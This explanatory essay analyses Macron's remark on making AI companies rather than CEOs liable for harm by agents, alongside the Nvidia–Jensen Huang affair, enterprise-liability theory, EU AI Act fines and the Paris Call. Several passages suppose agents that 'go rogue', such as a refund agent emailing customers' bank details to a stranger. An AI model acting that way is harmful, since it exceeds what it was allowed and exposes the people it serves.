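# Macron's view that AI liability should fall first on companies, not CEOs

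## What Macron said on 1 December 2026

Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, said in an interview shown on 1 December 2026 that AI companies should be legally responsible when their AI agents cause harm, and that he did not want to go after chief executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code, filling in forms on websites, sending messages or making payments, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. An agent can therefore do damage directly, without anyone approving each step, and someone then has to decide who is responsible. This legal responsibility is called liability, and whoever bears it may have to pay compensation or a fine, or serve a sentence.

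Macron was choosing whether that duty should fall on the company or on the people who run it. He was speaking to Alexander Burns of Politico, a US news outlet, which showed the interview at its Decoded Summit in San Francisco. The quoted wording comes from a Politico post on X and other outlets' reports, not from a transcript, and the versions differ in small ways that change the meaning quite a lot.

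### The wording

The closest thing to a record is Politico's own post, which appears in WCBM's *An Anduril Co-Founder Just Gave Emmanuel Macron a Brutal Reality Check* (2026). WCBM is a US radio station, and its piece is a repost of an article Dmitri Bolt wrote for the conservative site Townhall. In Politico's summary, Macron would hold AI companies "responsible when their agents go rogue and cause harm", though he "doesn't want to target CEOs like Sam Altman". The post quotes only one sentence from Macron, in which he told Burns that Altman is among those "clearly willing to engage in a serious discussion and serious regulation".

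Politico left Burns's question out of the post. Burns probably named Altman in it, since it would be odd for a French president to volunteer a judgement on one American executive, but that is a guess.

Bolt paraphrases Macron much as Politico does, writing that companies should be liable when their agents go rogue and that executives "shouldn't be personally targeted". Hindustan Times goes a little further in the summary line of *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat* (2026), writing that AI companies "rather than individual executives" such as Altman should bear legal responsibility when agents cause harm. According to other summaries of the interview, liability should fall on companies "first", ahead of chief executives.

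These accounts all come from one conversation, so they are not independent sources. Everything they report about liability is a journalist's paraphrase. The sentence Macron certainly spoke is about Altman and doesn't address who should be liable.

### The legal terms

"Responsible" and "liable" can each mean several things, and an everyday example shows the differences better than an AI agent does. Suppose a supermarket company buys an automatic door from a manufacturer, and the door closes on a customer and breaks her wrist.

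The supermarket company is a legal person. It owns the building, signed the contract for the door and has a bank account, all in its own name, and the customer can sue it. Under company liability, if she wins, the money comes out of the company's assets. The shareholders' shares may lose value, and the director who runs the company may lose her bonus or even her job, but neither they nor she owes the customer anything. Under personal liability, the director would have to pay out of her own savings or be tried for a crime herself.

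Civil liability is the duty to compensate the person harmed, here for medical bills and lost wages. Criminal liability means facing possible punishment by a criminal court. If the director had read three inspection reports about a failing sensor and kept the door running through the Christmas season anyway, to avoid losing sales by closing the entrance, a prosecutor might well investigate. In France a criminal court can convict companies as well as people, though it can fine a company but not imprison it.

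A regulator can fine a company for breaking rules, such as those on how often shops must have their doors inspected, even if no door has hurt anyone. The fine goes to the state, so a customer with a broken wrist gets none of it.

What the customer has to prove depends on the type of liability. If liability depends on fault, she must show that the supermarket did something a careful shop would not have done, such as skipping an inspection. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove carelessness. If the manufacturer is strictly liable for defective doors, she must still prove that the door had a defect and that the defect broke her wrist, but the manufacturer has to pay even if it tested every door and followed every standard. This is a large advantage for the customer, because any evidence of carelessness would be in someone else's files.

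In AI, the manufacturer's counterpart is the developer, the company that builds and supplies an AI model or system. The supermarket's counterpart is the deployer, the company or public body that uses the system in its own work. Suppose that, instead of a door, the supermarket bought an agent to handle refunds, and one night the agent emailed a few thousand customers' bank details to a stranger. The developer trained the agent, and the supermarket gave it access to the bank details. A customer seeking compensation may not know which of the two made the mistake, or whether either did.

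### What the remark leaves open

Macron may have meant compensation, criminal trials or fines from a regulator, and the published wording fits all three. The difference matters particularly for chief executives. Shielding them from compensation claims would mostly protect their savings, while shielding them from criminal prosecution would rule out prison altogether, since nobody else would be left to serve the sentence.

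Politico's phrase "their agents" suggests that Macron was thinking of developers, since a supermarket that uses an agent for refunds would not ordinarily be called an AI company. On that reading, he did not address the deployer, even though the deployer decides what the agent may access or change and is often the only company the victim has dealt with.

The descriptions of the harm also differ. Politico and Bolt both describe agents that "go rogue", which usually means doing something that neither the developer nor the user wanted. The Hindustan Times describes agents that cause harm, which is a much wider class. An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still hurt someone if the instructions were bad or came from a fraudster. A rule for rogue agents would miss those cases.

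Rogue behaviour also brings back the question of fault, because a victim will struggle to show that a company was careless when its agent did something nobody asked for or foresaw. Macron's remark is compatible with strict liability, under which companies would pay regardless of fault. It is also compatible with something much closer to ordinary negligence law, under which companies would pay only if they had been careless, and many victims would get nothing.

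### Whether companies come first or stand alone

The larger ambiguity is whether Macron meant that the company should be liable first, and its chief executive could also be held liable after it, or that only the company should be liable.

Even the order of priority can mean two things. In the supermarket case, it might mean that the customer can turn to the director only if the company runs out of money. Or it might mean that the director answers only for what she did herself. She would then owe nothing for a sensor that failed without warning, but could well be liable for ignoring the three inspection reports she had read. Under an exclusion, the reports would strengthen the case against the company but would not make her liable.

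The wording alone better supports reading Macron as excluding executives from liability than as placing them after companies. "Rather than" excludes them, and "doesn't want to target" and "shouldn't be personally targeted" suggest the same, though less firmly. Politico's post, Bolt's paraphrase and the Hindustan Times summary line don't use "first" or "before", and none of them describes a situation in which an executive could be held liable. A detailed order of liability would therefore be mostly the reader's inference.

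The exclusion is weak, though, because "target" is more a political word than a legal one. Macron may mean only that he has no plans for a law aimed at chief executives, which would leave in place whatever law already applies to directors who break it. His words are not enough to show that he wants executives to be immune.

The sentence about Altman also suggests that Macron was not stating a general rule. Insofar as Macron gave a reason for sparing Altman, it was that Altman is willing to talk seriously about regulation. That is a compliment, and perhaps also diplomacy towards a company whose cooperation France wants. The same reason would not apply to a chief executive who had fought every proposed rule and refused every meeting, and a legal exemption that depended on cooperation would be very strange.

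Macron's remarks support the conclusion that he wants the company to be held liable and is not seeking to pursue people like Altman. They do not show what he thinks should happen to a chief executive who personally ordered the dangerous conduct. The two readings differ mainly on that case, which is also the hardest one for anyone defending the exclusion.

### The standing of the remark

Macron was answering a journalist, and the reports of the interview mention no bill, decree or French government proposal. He could change little by decree, because French law requires a statute, passed by parliament, to determine who is guilty of a serious offence and what the penalty is.

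The remark fits what he had been saying in the weeks before. In November, the month he published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), he set out three priorities after talks with around 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI labs. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists them as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. "Developers" here means companies, so Macron was already emphasizing companies before his remark to Burns. But "accountability" is an even looser word than "responsibility", because a developer can be accountable by publishing a report or facing questions from a regulator, without paying anyone.

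### The reaction in San Francisco

The only direct reaction to the liability remark that has surfaced came at the same summit from Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the US defence technology company Anduril. He called Macron's comments "genuinely hilarious", arguing that "there's nothing that happens in France of relevance to technology".

Bolt agreed with Stephens and added figures. Mistral AI, the strongest French AI company, is valued at $13.5 billion, against more than $1 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the tracked performance of AI supercomputers, against just under 5 percent for Europe. These figures are good reason to doubt that France will build the leading models, but little reason to think it has no say over liability. A French customer whose wrist is broken by an imported door can sue the maker whether or not France has a door industry.

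Stephens's next remarks got less attention but are more useful. He said that a human being should always be accountable. He wondered whether Macron only meant that courts should not be able to imprison a chief executive. And he thought that where a chief executive is "directly involved in a decision that has human consequences", personal liability might be right, depending on the situation. He hedged all of this heavily, saying "I don't know" more than once. Although he began by ridiculing Macron, his view is consistent with the priority reading of Macron's remark, in which the company is normally liable and executives are liable for decisions they personally took. He disagrees with Macron on liability only if Macron meant to exclude chief executives from it altogether.

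Stephens also suggested that "you could view company liability as being personal liability for the executives". This is legally wrong, because the supermarket's director does not owe the customer money, but it might be partly right about incentives. A chief executive who owns a lot of the company's shares loses money when the company pays, and one who expects the board to fire him after a scandal risks losing his job. How much of the company's loss reaches the chief executive, and whether it changes what he does beforehand, are factual questions that are important for Macron's position, because if company liability already disciplines executives, there is little need to pursue them separately.

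In Europe, another part of the interview overshadowed the liability remark. *Macron warnt Europäer vor Abhängigkeit von Nvidia* (trend, 2026), an Austrian news agency report from the same evening, covers only his comments on Nvidia, the US company whose chips much of the AI industry depends on. *Emmanuel Macron veut diversifier les fournisseurs de semi-conducteurs en Europe* (Journal du Net, 2026) quotes him telling Politico that Europe's dependence on Nvidia remained very high and that he wanted to diversify its suppliers. Hindustan Times reported that Macron saw no security threat to France from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was then at the centre of an espionage affair, and that Macron was waiting for clarification from the United States.

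## Why Macron was asked whether Jensen Huang is a security risk

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent more than 11 hours answering questions behind closed doors from members of the US House on 1 December 2026, the day Politico showed its interview with Macron. The members were investigating Nvidia's business dealings and Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Almost any journalist interviewing a European president that week would have asked about him.

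The affair has nothing to do with AI agents, but here, as with the liability question, Macron talked mostly about the company rather than the man in charge.

### Eleven days away from the job

ABC15's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported on 12 November that Jensen Huang had resigned after revelations about an affair raised concerns about US national security. The concerns centred on Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia chips on a large scale.

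Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over as interim chief executive. News of a board committee on national security and exports came on 17 November. Euronews' *Nvidia crée un comité sur la sécurité nationale et les exportations* (2026) reported it along with a statement from the board's chair, Harvey Jones, that advanced chips and AI pose unprecedented challenges for national security. Only independent directors sit on the committee. A second committee of independent directors is investigating the affair itself, which Nvidia describes as news reports that Huang "has been the target of a foreign intelligence effort". That description doesn't address whether the foreign service obtained anything.

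The resignation looked final for a few days. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that Jones had said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that President Donald Trump then posted on Sunday 22 November that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. The board reinstated him the next day, eleven days after he left. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return.

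Those eleven days are relevant to Trae Stephens's point about executives' incentives. A chief executive did lose his job over a scandal, but he got it back in under two weeks with a president's support. This is one very odd case, so we can't learn much from it about chief executives in general.

On 3 December, two days after the closed House session, Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He had turned down an earlier invitation from Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*.

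### Whether chips reached China through Megaspeed

US export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. They are hard to enforce because Nvidia often doesn't know where its chips end up. It sells them to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell these to data centres and cloud companies. A server can go missing at any of those steps.

Huang no longer disputes the smuggling. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Megaspeed's involvement is still an allegation.

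Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the US Commerce and Justice departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, long before the scandal, when they noticed "suspicious activity" and worried that chips had gone to restricted destinations. Singapore opened a case in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, and its government has stressed that its investigation of Alice Huang is not about espionage. In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. US officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, who was still running it, before the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. She left the company on 30 August 2025.

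The two departments have promised to pursue Megaspeed "for any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether any did. Megaspeed has begun an internal investigation led by outside lawyers, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* raises the possibility that the company is a front for the Chinese government. Warren told the hearing that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai, and she accused Jensen Huang of lying when he claimed to have counted every one of them. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) reproduces her statement. She was relying partly on press reports, and she has opposed Nvidia's sales to China for some time.

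Huang's denial covers only what he and Nvidia believed. He is confident that Nvidia sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. He also said that he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he wanted to find out what had happened, according to Xinhua's *Le PDG de Nvidia affirme que la responsabilité de l'entreprise est de* (2026). These statements could all be true even if a warehouse full of Megaspeed's servers was running in Shanghai.

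Chinese companies can also benefit from advanced American chips without bringing them into China. In his opening statement, Scott mentioned reports of Chinese developers remotely using such chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). They rent computing time over the internet, as many startups do. When Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked about the companies that rent out this computing power, Huang replied that the end users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem.

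### Whether Alice Huang received confidential information

Whether chips reached China and whether Alice Huang learned anything secret from Nvidia's chief executive are separate questions, although the coverage tends to treat them as one. Either could have happened without the other.

Someone close to Jensen Huang might learn the design of an unreleased chip, the size of a customer's order, or how Nvidia expected to handle the next round of export rules. So far, the suspicion rests more on who Alice Huang may have been working for than on evidence that she obtained any particular secret.

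Huang told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information, that he had not imagined she was a spy or an intelligence agent, and that the US government had never briefed him about her. Two days earlier, according to trend, he told the House that he had passed on nothing confidential as far as he knew. That qualification was sensible, since he can only speak to what he knows he shared. A person gathering intelligence would hardly ask for a document stamped confidential, and might learn what she wanted from his everyday complaints about work.

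The US government has not determined who she is either. Xinhua reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a Chinese spy, and that the FBI was looking into her alleged ties to the Chinese government. Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an obvious interest in emphasizing the uncertainty, but the senators would probably have quoted a conclusion if the Justice Department had reached one.

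### Trump's assurance and the senators' doubts

Trump has been much firmer than Blanche. When Nvidia reinstated Huang, Trump called him a "Great Patriot and National Treasure". He added that, according to the attorney general, officials knew of nothing illegal that Huang had done and saw no danger to the country in having him back at Nvidia. A few days later, Trump again said Huang was not a threat and described him as essential to the world economy, according to Blick's *Trump assure que le patron de Nvidia n'est pas une menace* (2026). Nvidia's board also said it was confident that there was "no national security risk". On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

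These reassurances all come from the US government. The board based its confidence on what senior US officials told it, and Trump was citing his own attorney general. A lack of evidence also means more if somebody has looked for it, and according to Cedar News' *Etats-Unis* (2026), the Justice Department said it had not investigated Huang at all. Cedar News is a minor outlet and its report is only a few lines long, so I wouldn't rely heavily on it.

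Someone who has broken no law can still be a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service can make use of a person without their noticing. The board announced that there was no risk while the FBI was still trying to identify Alice Huang. Officials may know enough about Jensen Huang's side of the relationship to be confident of that whoever she turns out to be, but the public statements don't explain how.

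Senators from both parties were dissatisfied with Huang. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told him "I don't believe a single word that you say" and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members over what they had known. Huang conceded that he "did not volunteer" his relationships to the board. Katie Britt, another Republican, blamed his mistakes on arrogance rather than naivety. Scott promised to search for facts, "not a witch hunt", though he had already said that "our national security was jeopardized".

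Part of this anger is about trade policy. Britt's sharpest exchange with Huang was over his view that American companies should be free to sell older chips to China where the government permits it, which she called "totally unacceptable". That dispute would continue even if Alice Huang turned out to have no links to Chinese intelligence.

Neither Trump nor Warren is neutral. Warren told the hearing that Trump apparently still owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards his White House ballroom. She is one of Trump's best-known opponents and wants tighter regulation of AI. On the day of the hearing, Trump wrote that Congress should do its job but stop if it found nothing. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

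### What Macron could know

Macron gave his answer before the Senate hearing, and the reports of it don't quite match. Hindustan Times reports that he saw no threat from Huang. According to trend, he declined to comment on the espionage affair and praised Huang's obvious success and "impressive" path. Journal du Net reports that he saw no risk from Nvidia, rather than from Huang. He probably declined to judge the affair, said he knew of no danger to France, and left the rest to Washington, but it isn't certain whether he was clearing Nvidia or Huang.

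Someone can see no risk and still wait for clarification. Suppose a hospital learns that police are questioning the head of a company that supplies its medicines. The hospital can truthfully say that it has found nothing wrong with the medicines and still ask the police what they know, because they may have evidence it lacks.

France is in much the same position. The sales records, witnesses and FBI files are in the United States, and some of the other evidence is in Singapore. Macron's statement that he saw no risk is therefore weak evidence unless French intelligence has investigated independently, and the reports of the interview mention no French investigation. Macron also had reasons to be polite, since Trump had just called Huang a national treasure and France needs the chips.

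France would need to know what the FBI concludes about Alice Huang, and whether anything she learned concerned French customers, before it could make that provisional answer firm. A leaked design for a future chip would mainly hurt Nvidia, but a leaked list of what a French ministry or defence company had ordered, with delivery dates and locations, would be a French security problem. France would also want to know whether any diverted servers had passed through European intermediaries, and what evidence supported the assurance that US officials gave Nvidia's board. Simply repeating "no evidence of wrongdoing" would not answer any of these questions.

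### What France has at stake

Macron was more forthcoming about Nvidia itself. He told Politico that anyone building data centres today needs Nvidia. Europe is starting to diversify and other companies supply comparable equipment, he said, but dependence remains "very, very high". According to Journal du Net, he calls his response to this dependence "de-risking".

Macron helped create some of that dependence. On 11 June 2025 Nvidia and Mistral announced a partnership to build AI cloud services in France, and Macron phoned the heads of top French companies to win their backing, according to PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership*. According to Bloomberg's *Europe Seeks AI Independence to Avoid Tech ‘Colony’* (2025), he also hosted a dinner at the Élysée that month with Huang as the special guest, where guests toasted a deal to develop France's largest data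 centres. The first phase of the Mistral project called for 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. A month earlier Nvidia, Mistral, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX had announced a campus near Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of one of France's larger nuclear reactors. Nvidia also owns shares in Mistral.

With the partnership, French companies would no longer have to rent computing power from American cloud providers, which its backers presented as a step towards European sovereignty. But it shifts the dependence from the company that runs the data centre to the company that makes its chips.

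Diversifying will be slow because developers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another make takes time and money. The obvious alternatives, such as AMD's and Google's chips, are also American. Buying them would protect France against a shortage or price rise at Nvidia, but not against US export restrictions. Macron's other aim, faster investment, also conflicts with diversifying. He called for it two days after the interview, as reported in Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026), and a country building data centres quickly will mostly use the chips it can get now.

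None of this depends on Huang's conduct. If he had stayed away for good in November, France would have needed as many Nvidia chips under Kress. If France had already bought half its chips elsewhere, that would not have undone a leak about the other half. An investigation can deal with the risk from one person, and removing him may end it, but reducing reliance on one supplier takes years of buying from others.

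The two risks could still become connected if Congress responds to the affair with stricter export rules, because French buyers may then face delays or new conditions although they did nothing wrong. Nvidia has already developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify the identity and location of its chips after sale, and Huang acknowledged that not every customer or country would accept it. A French defence laboratory might well object to an American company knowing where its chips are, but with only one realistic supplier, it would have little power to refuse.

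## The case for holding the company liable first

Macron didn't explain why companies should be liable ahead of the people who run them, apart from his compliment to Altman. American judges and law professors worked out most of an explanation in the twentieth century, when they considered injuries from exploding bottles and faulty cars. Under their theory, called enterprise liability, a business that profits from a risky activity should pay for the injuries it causes, just as it pays for wages and electricity.

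### Paying the victim

In the early 1940s a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress in California. She couldn't show what the bottler had done wrong. The state's supreme court let her win in 1944 by allowing the jury to infer carelessness. One of the judges, Roger Traynor, thought this was too indirect and wrote that the manufacturer should pay whether or not it had been careless. An injury can ruin the person who suffers it, but a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over the price of every bottle.

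The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. If an agent drains €5 million from customers' accounts, a developer with ten million subscribers can cover the loss by charging each one 50 cents. Few chief executives could pay that out of savings. Even very rich ones tend to hold their wealth in the company's shares, which are worth least just after a disaster.

Nuclear law takes this reasoning further than almost any other field. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, to which France belongs, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident regardless of fault and must carry insurance or other financial security. With narrow exceptions, victims cannot claim from anyone else, including the reactor's builder and the operator's chief executive.

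One objection is that some harms are too large for even a company to pay for. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI companies, Anthropic warned investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

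The worst AI disasters could cause more damage than a company can pay for. That is a serious problem for anyone relying on compensation, but suing executives instead wouldn't solve it. If a company worth a trillion dollars can't pay, its chief executive can't either. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different fix, which still takes the money from the company. Because courts can't collect after the worst disasters, they would charge the company extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

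### Control over the agent

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The developer of an AI agent chooses how to train it, how long to test it and when to release it, and can usually withdraw it from every customer overnight. The victim can rarely avoid the accident as cheaply, and may not know that an agent was involved.

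David Vladeck applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in *Machines without Principals* (2014). If a car crashes and nobody can work out why, he would make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. He also suggested treating the companies that built the car as a common enterprise, so that an injured pedestrian would not have to find out whether the camera, the brakes or the software had failed. This would help the supermarket customer whose bank details an agent emailed to a stranger, since she can't tell whether the developer or the supermarket made the mistake.

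But if control is the reason for liability, it seems odd to hold only the company liable, because a company controls things only through people. Someone decides whether to release a model in March or June, and in an AI company that person may well be the chief executive.

A defender of company liability can answer that a CEO makes decisions about a model with the company's staff and information, and largely for its benefit. The company also remains liable after the CEO leaves, which matters because the harm may appear only later, when a successor may have kept the model running. The argument from control is therefore a good reason to make the company pay first, but it doesn't justify exempting executives, which Macron apparently wants to do.

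### When many people contributed

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about "the problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum made the same point about software in the 1990s, and it fits AI agents well.

Suppose an engineer at the developer cut a test from two weeks to one because earlier versions had passed it easily. A manager at the supermarket accepted the default permissions. A colleague noticed that the agent could email anyone, and reported it to a team busy with something else. None of them did anything outrageous, and a prosecutor would struggle to convict any of them. A customer suing a company for negligence can point to the whole sequence, and under strict liability she doesn't need to reconstruct it.

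Looking for an individual to blame can also lead to the wrong person. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided against charging the company and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in Vasquez's position, who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

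Uber paid the family quickly, while the search for a guilty person took five years and ended with the driver, without reaching Uber's chief executive.

"Many hands" is also a convenient excuse. Sometimes one person did decide, like the supermarket director who read three inspection reports and kept the door running. If the company always pays and nobody looks further, it can treat victims as a running cost. The best reply is that a claim against the company often uncovers emails and test results that show who decided what, and a prosecutor can then use them if the law still allows a case against the director.

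### Fear of ruin or prison

Companies also need to learn about problems with their own products. A chief executive who could go to prison over an incident has reasons to avoid learning about it, keep concerns out of writing and discourage engineers from filing reports.

Aviation regulators take this risk seriously. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This helps regulators learn about near misses that pilots might otherwise not report. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

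Reinier Kraakman raised a related worry about managers in a 1984 article on corporate liability. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a manager has one career and one set of savings. If he bears the full loss from a failure but gets only a small share of the benefit from success, he will demand much more pay or avoid the risk. For example, a hospital AI agent might prevent a hundred medication errors for each one it causes. A chief executive who faced prosecution for the one error, and got no credit for the hundred prevented, would probably not deploy it.

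However, companies can also hide things. Jennifer Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that if a company is liable for every offence its staff commit, it may look less hard for them, because whatever it finds can be used against it. Moving liability from the chief executive to the company would not remove the motive for silence. She and Kraakman later argued for lower penalties for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. Regulators can fairly easily adjust a company's penalty in this way, but they can also offer leniency to individuals, as the pilots' scheme shows.

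This is the weakest of the four arguments if it is meant to protect all executives. It is a good argument against punishing honest mistakes, but it doesn't justify protecting a chief executive who hides an incident, because the threat of prison for hiding one would push him to disclose it.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI sold or used in Europe, already holds companies responsible first. Authorities can fine developers (which the Act calls providers), deployers, importers and distributors. An individual can be one of these, such as a freelancer who sells her own system, but a CEO doesn't become one just by running a company that is. If OpenAI broke the rules, the Act's fines would fall on the company, not on its CEO, Sam Altman.

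| Breach | Share of worldwide annual turnover | Fixed amount | Who imposes the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 7% | €35 million | National authorities |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | 3% | €15 million | National authorities |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | 1% | €7.5 million | National authorities |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 3% | €15 million | European Commission |

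The maximum fine is normally whichever of the two figures is higher. When national authorities fine small and medium-sized companies, the lower one applies.

General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks. Suppose a developer of such models had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year, and the Commission finds that it negligently skipped required safety testing on its most advanced model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent would be only €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

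These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Even the full €600 million would be modest for a company that investors value at €1 trillion, at about 0.06 percent of its value.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission can fine a developer only if it shows that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so this is not strict liability.

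The main change in 2026 came in May, when negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. They postponed the rules for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules to August 2028. The delay spares many deployers for now, but the Commission keeps its powers over the developers of general-purpose models, the companies Macron seemed to have in mind.

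For compensation, victims have to rely on national law and on the EU's rules for defective products, which now cover software.

### What Macron asked of companies in November

Macron has defended the EU's AI rules in front of people they apply to. The Irish Examiner's *Macron defends EU AI rules and vows crackdown on child ‘digital abuse’* quotes him as saying that "safe spaces win in the long run" at an event Altman attended. But when Macron gathered governments and AI companies in Paris on 9 November 2026, he asked them for promises rather than new laws.

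The Paris Call affirms "responsibility and accountability for all actors in the AI ecosystem", depending on their role. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of the most advanced models commit to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". They also commit to build a shutdown mechanism into any model they still control, even one in training or used only by their own staff. They promise a clear internal governance structure with defined responsibilities and independent oversight.

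The passage of the Call closest to Macron's later remark is addressed to governments and has them recognize that legal frameworks should "clarify responsibilities and accountability in case of large-scale damages". Its stated reasons are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. A clear rule that the company pays would serve both aims, but the Call doesn't adopt that rule or any other. It doesn't say whether liability should depend on fault, or mention personal liability for executives.

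Chief executives signed the text on behalf of their companies. A role-based principle could easily cover them too, since running a company is a role, but the text doesn't extend it to them. The text would also have been a natural place for Macron to exclude executives from liability, if he had wanted to, but he didn't.

Macron's own summary was even vaguer. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces his post in French, where the third priority is to "responsabiliser" those who develop models. Open Magazine translated this as holding them accountable, which is fair but slightly strong. The word can mean getting someone to take responsibility without involving a court, as when a teacher gives pupils a classroom duty.

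The French AI safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth, which seems right. The text contains no penalties, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The promise to support outside testing is qualified twice in one sentence, first by "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and then by "as appropriate", so a developer that refused a test could probably argue that it had kept its word.

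Macron did get large developers to sign the Paris call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies on the first day, and the list stayed open to others. The Dutch list a day later adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks.

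Neither the Call nor the interview would make a company pay anyone. The AI Act's fines and ordinary compensation law can already do that, and Macron hasn't said what he would add to them.

### Huang would regulate products

Jensen Huang also wants responsibility to fall somewhere other than on individuals, but he focuses on products. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his remarks to journalists in September at an AI meeting hosted by King Charles in Scotland. Huang said that AI is a technology and social media is a product, so lawmakers should regulate the products that use AI. Healthcare, transport and entertainment already have their own rules.

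Huang opposes a separate body of law for AI technology itself, which is roughly what the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is. Reports often overstate this as opposition to AI laws in general. He said authorities should watch for cases where a deployment "goes wrong", and that any new laws they need should be added to existing ones. He also wants companies to test products in sealed laboratories and delay those that aren't safe enough, as they would with a car or an aircraft engine.

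Under Macron's approach, the victim of a rogue refund agent would seek compensation from the AI company, while under Huang's she would probably seek it from whoever sold the finished product, perhaps a small software firm that had built it on another company's model. Huang's approach suits his own company rather well, since Nvidia sells chips, which are another step removed from the product. He could still be right, because a bank's regulator knows more about what a faulty payment does to a customer than a general AI regulator would.

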